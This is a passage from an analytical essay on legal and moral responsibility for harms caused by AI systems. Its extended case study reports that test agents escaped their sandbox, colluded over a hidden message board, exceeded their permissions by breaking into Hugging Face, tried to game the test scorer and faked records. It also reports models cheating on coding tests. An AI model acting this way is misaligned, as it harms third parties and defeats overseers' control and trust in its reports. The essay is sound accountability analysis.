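The distinctions are useful, but the scores are less reliable because they depend on the reference time. If a court chose one hour instead of 24, the recommender company's score would fall to 0.32, and the company would no longer count as able to know. With the 24-hour reference time, a six-month clinical study with a 1% chance of error would score about 0.005, although people expect drug companies to run such studies. The reference time has to increase with the seriousness of the harm, and choosing it means deciding how much effort the company should have made.

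The score also measures the quality of a check, regardless of what the check finds. In one example, a reliable safety check finds too many failures in a medical device, and Perrier treats this result as a low score, though by his formula the check should score highly.

### Blaming the process

A company that knows about a risk can still obscure its responsibility by blaming the software. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone launders their agency when they act through a technology or process and let it stop others from demanding an account of the bad results.

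One of their examples is Facebook's automated advertising system. In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that it let advertisers target people interested in "Jew hater", a category the system had generated from what users typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that the company had never intended or anticipated this use, "and that is on us". She could have used the lack of intent and foresight as an excuse, but she accepted that the company had to answer for an automated choice that no employee had made.

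Gervais and Nay warn that users and developers can also use an agent's autonomy to avoid blame. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can truthfully say that he asked only for a report, and the developer can truthfully say that it sold a general-purpose tool.

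Rubel, Castro and Pham's idea of laundering responsibility explains what is wrong with saying only that "the agent chose to do it", but it does not show that the user or the developer is to blame for the copying. People can launder responsibility only if they already have some. The first question is therefore whether the developer could have foreseen unlawful copying and limited it. If so, blaming the agent's choice obscures the developer's failure. If nobody could have foreseen the copying and the developer opens its records to investigators, that explanation may be honest.

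A finding about the agent's intention can also be used to obscure the developer's responsibility. When a company says that its recommender did not intend to disturb anyone's sleep, Ward's test supports the statement. But the statement does not explain why the company rewarded only hours watched.

### Hindsight and many hands

Developers can fairly object that harms look more predictable after they happen. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed. In this second group, 57% judged the city negligent, although the information available beforehand was the same.

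The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before the event. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is good evidence of what Anthropic knew at the time. Judgments about what OpenAI knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 should likewise rest on documents written before the break-in. Hindsight can still mislead, because a long list of possible dangers will usually contain one that seems to fit the accident. A critic should therefore also show that the warning was specific enough to suggest a precaution and that the developer had reason to take it seriously.

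Another objection is that so many people contribute to an AI system that none of them is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, a hospital may connect it to patient records, and a doctor may type the request. An engineer who wrote a small part of the scoring program may have had no way of knowing where others would use it.

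This is often a good defence for the engineer. It is weaker for the companies, because sharing blame with others does not reduce a company's own. If the developer hid a known fault and the hospital skipped its own tests, each is to blame for its own decision, whatever the other did. The developer also controls things that no one else can change. For example, a doctor who checks the result for one patient cannot retrain the agent.

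### The risk that remains

Useful systems also cause harm that nobody can reasonably prevent. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) imagines a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling beside the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. If the designer's cars face this choice 100,000 times, the expected results are as follows.

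| Design | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 300 | 300 |
| Always change lanes | 100 | 200 |

Thoma thinks that a driver who faces the choice once might reasonably stay in lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. But a designer decides for all the cases at once, and changing lanes is almost certain to kill fewer people overall. The chance of more than 250 deaths is about 0.7%. Thoma therefore thinks it is unfair to hold the car's owner responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the designer's position.

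The designer who makes the cars change lanes still expects about 200 deaths, but she is not to blame for them if no affordable design would do better. She would be to blame for any deaths that a cheap sensor repair could have prevented. Developers who excuse a harm as residual risk therefore have to show that it would remain after reasonable precautions.

Zhong and colleagues found one case where more cheating came with better performance and another where it came without a measurable benefit. Letting agents submit several attempts raised their average success on ordinary bug-fixing tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. A developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff for some uses. In the other case, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on puzzles from 92% to 1% and made no statistically significant difference to performance on the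 ordinary versions. A developer who knew this and kept the looser prompt could not claim that the extra cheating was needed to make the product useful.

Luck also affects which developers come under scrutiny. Two companies may release equally risky agents with the same safeguards, and only one may have a customer who suffers serious harm. That company may have to pay compensation, but its decision was no worse than the other's and it deserves no more blame.

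### Whether blame discourages testing

If critics and courts treat test results as proof that a developer knew about a danger, developers may prefer not to test. Reuters reported in November 2025 that US school districts suing Meta had accused it in court filings of stopping a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Whichever account is right, the districts could cite the findings only because Meta had begun the study.

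Skipping a cheap, reliable test does not protect a company from blame, since Perrier would count that as constructive knowledge or wilful blindness. *ImpossibleBench* and similar tests are public, so developers of coding agents can no longer say they had no practical way to check for cheating.

This reply does not cover tests that nobody has invented yet. Before November 2025, few people would have blamed a developer for failing to check whether cheating in training led to sabotage. When Anthropic's researchers ran that experiment, they warned everyone else about the danger but also made their own company answerable for it. If discovering a danger were enough for blame, the companies that did the most original safety research would be exposed to the most blame.

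Developers should be judged by what they do with their test results. Suppose one company finds that its agent cheats on 10% of tasks, changes the training, warns its customers and reduces the rate to 1%. A second company never tests for cheating and sells an agent that cheats on 10% of tasks. The first company is less to blame, even though it knew more. If it had only published the 10% figure, it would have helped its customers protect themselves, but it would still have to explain why it hadn't changed the training, which its customers could not do.

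## Does the law accept the defence that nobody intended the harm?

The law usually does not accept this defence, because most claims for compensation depend on other questions, such as whether a company took reasonable care or sold a defective product. But some rules treat an act as wrong only if it was done for a particular purpose. A company that acted without that purpose has not broken the rule, even if it clearly foresaw the harm.

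### Wrongs defined by their purpose

A trader commits spoofing if he places orders that he means to cancel, so that other traders react to demand that isn't there. Traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, so a cancelled order can be lawful or criminal depending on why the trader placed it. The US commodities regulator has said that even reckless trading does not count as spoofing.

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes how prosecutors won the first US criminal conviction for spoofing. Michael Coscia had asked a programmer for software that would act "like a decoy". The software placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, or as soon as another trader began to fill them. The programmer's testimony about Coscia's instructions made the purpose easy to prove.

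Bathaee then imagines a self-learning trading system. Its designer tells it to maximise profit and gives it market data and a Twitter account. It learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to repost news before and after its trades. A share price collapses, and the system makes money. The designer never asked it to mislead anyone and didn't know that it would. Bathaee concludes that a rule requiring intent to move prices would almost never make the designer liable. He was probably negligent in not forbidding phantom orders, but negligence does not meet the rule's requirement of intent.

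Under Ward's test, the system itself may well have intended to move the market. If it places phantom orders because other traders' reactions raise its profit, those reactions are a means to that profit. An investigator could check this in a simulation by making the price rise regardless and seeing whether the phantom orders stop. They could do this even if nobody could read the system's internal workings. But the system is not a legal person, and no human defendant shared its purpose. Ayres and Balkin warn that using AI might give people immunity where liability depends on intention, and the warning is most justified for this kind of rule.

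The difference between intended and foreseen harm matters less in securities fraud, because most federal appeals courts accept an extreme form of recklessness in place of intention. A designer who noticed the system placing phantom orders and left it running would have a much weaker defence than one who never knew.

A similar rule governs discrimination under the US Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this unequal effect did not by itself violate equal protection and that the applicants also had to show a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, the Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured military veterans for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly foresaw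 the effect on women. The Court upheld the law because they had not chosen it "because of" that effect, but at most "in spite of" it. The decision therefore depended on the distinction between a goal or means and a foreseen side effect.

Bathaee applies *Davis* to a judge who uses an AI system to recommend sentences. If the system learned from biased decisions, it may repeat the bias, perhaps by relying on postcodes that correlate with race. A defendant would struggle to bring a constitutional claim, because no official wanted the result. Congress wrote a different rule for employment. Since 1971, US courts have interpreted the Civil Rights Act to prohibit hiring tests that disproportionately exclude a racial group, unless the employer can justify them by the needs of the job. An employer with a biased hiring system can therefore break that law without intending to discriminate.

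Other rules depend on what a speaker believed. In another of Bathaee's examples, a bank uses AI to value the homes behind the mortgage investments it sells, and the valuations are wrong. US securities law treats a valuation as an opinion, so an investor generally has to show that the bank did not believe the valuation or left out important facts about how the bank reached it. The bank can reply that it tested the system and trusted the results. If nobody can tell how the system weighed the evidence, the investor will struggle to show what the bank left out.

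### What the programmer knew

When software acts without human involvement at the time, a court may have to consider someone's earlier state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault in 2017 at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left the market with hardly any orders. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then used a price its programmer had set for such situations, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual rate. The buyers were customers whose holdings Quoine's software was selling off. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

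Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake. At common law, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if the other side knew of it, and nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected its programmer's choices. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) therefore examined what the programmer knew. It decided that he neither knew nor should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and that he had not acted to take advantage of such a mistake.

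Four judges formed the majority that upheld B2C2's victory, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Lord Mance dissented, and *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. Like negligence, his approach does not depend on what the programmer happened to think of.

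Under the majority's approach, a programmer still cannot excuse himself by saying he did not foresee the exact mistake, because knowing the type of mistake is enough. He also cannot rely on having been unaware of the problem when he finished the code if he later learns of it and leaves the program running to profit from it. By analogy, a company that discovers from its logs that its recommender is exploiting viewers could not rely on what its engineers believed before release.

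The analogy to *Quoine* is limited because the case concerned contracts and a program whose author had set every rule. The developer of a learning system chooses the reward and training tasks but not each response. A court could ask whether the developer knew that the reward would favour exploiting people's mistakes, but the court in *Quoine* did not decide whether that is the right question.

### Objective or effect

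Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by writing effects into a rule. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

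Under the Act's preamble, the ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and apply the ban to systems that manipulate people even though nobody meant them to. For example, a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they win better feedback from users. The preamble makes some allowance for companies when the distortion of people's behaviour comes from outside factors that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

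The habit-forming recommender could fall under the ban if its content impaired viewers' judgement badly enough and the resulting insomnia were serious. The company could not defend itself by saying that it wanted only viewing hours. The chatbot that leaves out a warning about alcohol to save words is a harder case. Its answer misleads people, but a company could argue that brevity is not a manipulative or deceptive technique. The words "or the effect" apply to the distortion of behaviour, so the ban still requires a prohibited technique.

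### When a claimant need not prove intention

A person who wants compensation can usually choose a rule that makes no reference to intention. Each rule requires proof of something else.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable kind of injury. |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury. |
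| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of his work, and it caused the injury. |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is of a kind the law treats as abnormally dangerous, and the danger that makes it so caused the injury. |

People who are harmed unintentionally usually sue for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as follows: people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as well as for their wilful acts. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, pointed out that most AI systems then in use helped people make decisions, in fields such as medicine and financial advice, rather than acting autonomously. With such tools, a court can also ask whether the user was careless. When an agent acts by itself, the user may not have made a decision that the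 court can examine, so more depends on what the developer should have foreseen.

Foreseeability can be a serious obstacle to liability. The legal scholar Huberman warns that harm from a machine that learns may be impossible to trace to wrongdoing by its designer, manufacturer or user. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* separates harms caused by human design, such as a flaw in the code, from those caused by an AI system's own judgement, which people influenced but did not design. But people can still foresee the general kind of harm a system's own judgement might cause, such as cheating on tests.

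### The social media trials

The claims against social media companies closely resemble the example of the habit-forming recommender. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old who said that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube since childhood had made her anxious and depressed. Her lawyers challenged the design of the services rather than the content on them. If her account is right, the companies' goal was to keep users engaged, her compulsive use was a means to that goal, and her illness was a side effect.

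The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, which owns Instagram, had seven questions. The jurors had to decide, among other things, whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether it knew or should have known that the service was likely to be dangerous to minors, and whether a reasonable company would have warned them. They answered yes to all seven, without having to decide whether anyone wanted her to become ill.

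The jurors also held Google, which owns YouTube, liable. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* reports a 10–2 vote against both companies. The award was $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that the jury found that the apps were deliberately addictive and that executives knew it. The answers on Meta's verdict form do not establish this, because a juror could answer yes while believing that Meta had not known of the danger but should have.

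Punitive damages required more than carelessness. On a separate form from the Los Angeles Superior Court, the jurors found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They could find this without finding an intention to injure, because the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, defines malice to include despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. In a 1979 case, the California Supreme Court held that driving while drunk could be malice if the driver consciously disregarded the probable danger. Any injury such a driver causes is usually a side effect of trying to get somewhere.

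The companies had a stronger argument about causation, since many other things in Kaley's life could have contributed to her illness. But as an attorney explains in an analysis for Thomson Reuters (2026), negligence only has to be a substantial factor in an injury, not the sole cause.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of its content. This mattered because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

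Few of the later cases have produced decisions. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* on 2 November that the second Los Angeles trial had also ended in a settlement and that the next trials were due to begin in March. Thousands of claims remain. Settlements may show that companies fear losing, but they do not decide any point of law.

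In New Mexico, a jury found Meta liable for misleading young people about safety on its platforms, and the state's judgments against it over harm to children reached $942 million. That case is weaker evidence about liability for side effects, because misleading users was a wrong in itself. The Los Angeles verdict more directly addresses the objection that intention-based definitions let companies escape blame. The jury held two companies liable for an illness without requiring proof that they intended to cause it, though the verdict may be overturned on appeal.

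### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, California has also barred a different defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (section 1714.46, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule, which began as a bill called AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

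Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong to establish liability. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The line between the barred argument and the permitted ones may be hard to draw. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files to free up space for its task. The developer cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the agent chose to delete them, but it can argue that no test available at the time would have revealed the danger. It might also combine the two by saying that the agent learned this behaviour by itself, so nobody could have predicted it. A court could sensibly ignore the claim that the agent learned the behaviour by itself and require evidence that nobody could have predicted it. Many developers know that agents learn unexpected shortcuts, so the fact that no one programmed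 a particular shortcut does not show that it was unforeseeable.

### Defective products

Product liability focuses on what the developer sold rather than how it behaved. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other US states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings the inquiry close to negligence. For the recommender, the alternative might be a version that turns off autoplay at midnight.

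American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

Under the new Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer therefore cannot use its lack of intention or the system's autonomy as a defence.

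The claimant must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

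Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include medically recognised psychological injury, so a viewer with diagnosed insomnia might qualify but one who was merely tired probably would not. A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is demanding because the company's own ignorance of the defect is not enough.

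### Misconduct on the job

An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not currently extend to AI agents, because an agent is not an employee and has no legal duties of its own, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the company would be liable.

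Weil, a law professor, considers what would happen if the law did give agents such duties. In his example, a nightclub is liable if a bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Likewise, a company would be liable if its agent misbehaved while doing its assigned task, but probably not if the agent pursued a goal it had acquired in training that its developers had not intended.

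The first half of this distinction would cover the typical harmful side effect. The recommender disturbs its viewer's sleep while doing the task the company assigned it. If a person would be at fault for treating the viewer the same way, the company would have to pay, whether or not the recommender intended the harm.

The second half would make liability depend on what the agent was trying to do, which is often hard to establish. It could also give a careless company an excuse because its training had gone especially badly. Suppose a delivery robot learned to run to the end of every corridor, much as the first CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, and injured someone after passing the right door. The company could say that the robot was pursuing its own goal, like the jealous bouncer. But the company's training gave the robot its goal, whereas the nightclub did not cause the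 bouncer's jealousy.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a court would not need to decide what the agent intended. American law already applies strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in this category because it also carries a substantial risk that remains after reasonable precautions.

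He also thinks negligence is too hard to prove. A claimant would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing an advanced model, when even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims they want it to have. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the claimant would not need to identify the precaution the developer should have taken.

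Strict liability gives developers a reason to consider limiting an agent's access to other people's systems, or not releasing an agent whose behaviour they understand poorly. Bathaee objects that strict liability cannot encourage precautions against harms that no one can foresee. That is true of precautions against a specific unforeseeable harm, but a developer can limit access or withhold an agent without predicting what harm it would do.

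The two rules differ most when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The table compares three imaginary agents that would each still cause some harm. It assumes that the developer cares only about its own profit, and that courts judging negligence consider the developer's precautions but not the decision to release the agent.

| Agent | Developer's profit | Benefit to others | Remaining harm | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
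|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3m | None | £5m | Released | Not released |
| B | £3m | £4m | £5m | Released | Not released |
| C | £7m | None | £5m | Released, victims bear the loss | Released, developer pays |

Agent A does more harm than good, so strict liability gives the better result. With Agent C, the choice of rule determines only who pays, and there is a good argument that the company making the profit should. Agent B supports the case for negligence, because it brings £7 million of benefits and does £5 million of harm, but the developer would lose £2 million by releasing it under strict liability. An agent that helped hospitals find faults in their equipment might be like Agent B if patients gained far more than the hospitals paid.

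Negligence law also distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, so a finding against a company is partly a criticism of its conduct. The standard of care is not always as unclear as Weil suggests, since a court can ask whether the developer of a coding agent ran public tests such as *ImpossibleBench*.

Bathaee proposes a middle position that depends on how autonomously the AI acts. He would largely keep the existing tests of intention and causation where AI only assists a human decision. Where it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent the system was, what limits its creators or users placed on it and how closely they monitored it. This test is close to negligence, but it would give companies a clear reason not to release an opaque agent without supervision.

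Unlike this compromise, strict liability does not discourage testing. The developer pays compensation for any harm its system causes, whatever its tests reveal, so it gains by discovering a danger early.

Neither rule works well when the harm is larger than the developer could pay for. Weil therefore wants compulsory liability insurance, starting when a company first uses a model internally. Because some risks are too large to insure, he would also let courts award punitive damages in proportion to the uninsurable risk, even when the actual damage was small. That would give developers a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. But courts would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not occur, and experts' estimates might differ enormously.

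Bills in Rhode Island and New York would adopt part of this approach. As Weil describes them, they apply when an AI system does something for which a person would be liable. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent about it, the original developer would have to pay, however careful it had been. Others' lack of intent would therefore help establish the developer's liability.

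## What does the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents.

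Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

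In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

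### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test they were given. That may fairly describe OpenAI's own intentions. But if Ward's test of intention is right, it is wrong about the agents' intentions, because they would not have broken in if they already had what they were looking for.

METR thinks that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into its target. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Earlier accounts had assumed that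 the agents were looking for answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass.

They were apparently mistaken about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the second check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The attack was therefore unnecessary, but the verdict on intention does not change, because the agents believed the information was worth having.

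METR's finding about motive is probable rather than certain. It is based on the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR's researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

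METR's account fits the circumstances better. An agent that can already calculate its flag gains little from an answer key, and many of the agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

Whether the agents wanted the scorer's details or the solutions, they intended the break-in, because they needed to get into Hugging Face to obtain either. Some agents probably wanted both, since the classifier found signs of interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 and in solutions or records in 89. An agent that wanted both resembles Louis with his two intended victims, because it loses its reason to break in only if it is guaranteed both.

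One agent accidentally came close to undergoing the behavioural version of the test. It had organised much of the earlier work on cheating, and it sent other agents to look at Hugging Face's systems, hoping they might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. When those agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face, as one would expect if access was only a means. METR cautions that the record of this agent ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Researchers could run a better test by explaining the scorer to fresh agents and seeing whether they still attacked. METR could not try this with the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

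However, not all the agents were pursuing their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others cheat. Others seem to have joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it had plenty of budget left and could help the wider group. Training rewards may explain how the agents came to behave this way, but an agent that gives up its own chance of passing is not maximising its score. In the formal models, its utility has to include the other agents' success.

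### What they knew about the harm

Hugging Face had to shut the agents out, replace stolen credentials and work out what had happened, which meant reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By Ward's test, this work was a side effect, because the agents would have had just as much reason to attack if the cleanup had taken no effort.

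Hugging Face's loss of privacy is harder to classify as intended or merely foreseen. An agent that reads a private file intends to read it, and the owner's loss of secrecy is much the same event from the owner's side. This is the problem of closeness again. In a diagram with separate variables for "the agent has the file" and "the file is no longer private", the second would be a side effect, but few people would accept that as a description of theft.

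The agents had information that should have stopped them. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted that it had permission to attack only its target server, not Hugging Face. Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third had a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk, though it went on using other stolen credentials. These findings make it hard to maintain Fortune's suggestion in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is compatible with METR's findings, because an agent can know that it has no right to be somewhere and still try not to do damage.

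Some agents also faked parts of the record of their actions. METR found such fakes in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests. When a person hides what he did, a court may infer that he knew it was wrong. The inference is weaker here, because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. The faking does show that they expected the scorer to reject what they had done.

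Many agents knew, in the functional sense, that they had no permission. More than 90% of the agents that had been using the message board before the attack took part in it, and very few held back after raising an ethical doubt. A court looking for a consistent attitude to Hugging Face's interests would find that some copies of the same two models refused, some held back in part and others participated fully.

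### What OpenAI knew, date by date

OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape their limits before July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of METR's publication, 26 June.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could learn | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Testing and training continued. |
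| 26 June | METR published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. | OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text beforehand. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and reaching other parts of the network. | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After a breakdown, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. |
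| 7 July | The repairs were complete. | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| 10–13 July | OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. | Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July and were inside its main systems from 11 July. |

On 26 June, METR (2026) reported a warning sign in one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, after testing it on software tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. OpenAI cannot say that it missed this, since its lawyers had approved METR's post. But Sol accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents in the attack, and cheating on a test falls short of attacking anyone outside it.

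The events of May were closer to what happened in July. On 26 May, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack. If an employee saw the May activity at the time, they knew that agents were already entering other people's accounts at the company the agents would later break into. OpenAI reports only that the internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access.

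No one has produced evidence that OpenAI acted in order to get into Hugging Face, which rules out purpose. Knowledge is also very hard to establish. Someone at OpenAI would have had to be practically certain that the agents would enter another company's systems without permission, but on 7 July OpenAI had just repaired the weaknesses it knew about.

### Reckless or careless

Recklessness is a more serious possibility. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June knew that agents in a hacking test had found a way to communicate and were moving through the network, and they let the run continue. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July could have known that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If one person knew all of this and resumed the tests without caring what the agents might do, that person consciously disregarded a risk.

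The knowledge may have been spread across several people, however. OpenAI says that during the repairs, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But the responders of 27 June had already identified the board. Under *Tesco v Nattrass*, what they knew would not count as the company's knowledge unless they were among the people who directed it, but under *Bank of New England*, jurors could combine it with what others found on 5 July. The failure to pass the information on is itself a reason to criticise how OpenAI organised its response.

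OpenAI's repairs are also evidence against recklessness. It removed a shared password, blocked the routes it knew agents had used and restricted their requests before it restarted the tests. A developer that takes precautions against a risk has not disregarded it, even if the precautions are poor. The repairs fixed specific weaknesses but did not change the agents' tendency to look for more, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

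Negligence is the easiest level of fault to support. OpenAI says its controls were meant to address risks including unauthorised network activity, so it had foreseen the general kind of accident, which was all the foresight the court required in *Hughes*. By 5 July, OpenAI had also seen agents defeat those controls.

OpenAI answers that the particular combination was new, and attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks that could not be solved, models that kept trying, and messages that drew other agents in. It also says that the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in the software. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but adds that this is clear "with the benefit of hindsight". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the same report more critically, as showing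 that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

The reply is good against the charge that OpenAI should have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate against Hugging Face. It is weaker against the charge that OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June. Stopping would have delayed a test, and the agents were already moving through the network, so OpenAI could have foreseen that they might get out of it without knowing who the victim would be.

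Other precautions are harder to judge fairly. The main ones in OpenAI's report are these:

- OpenAI already used software to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had concentrated less on research runs. It says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.
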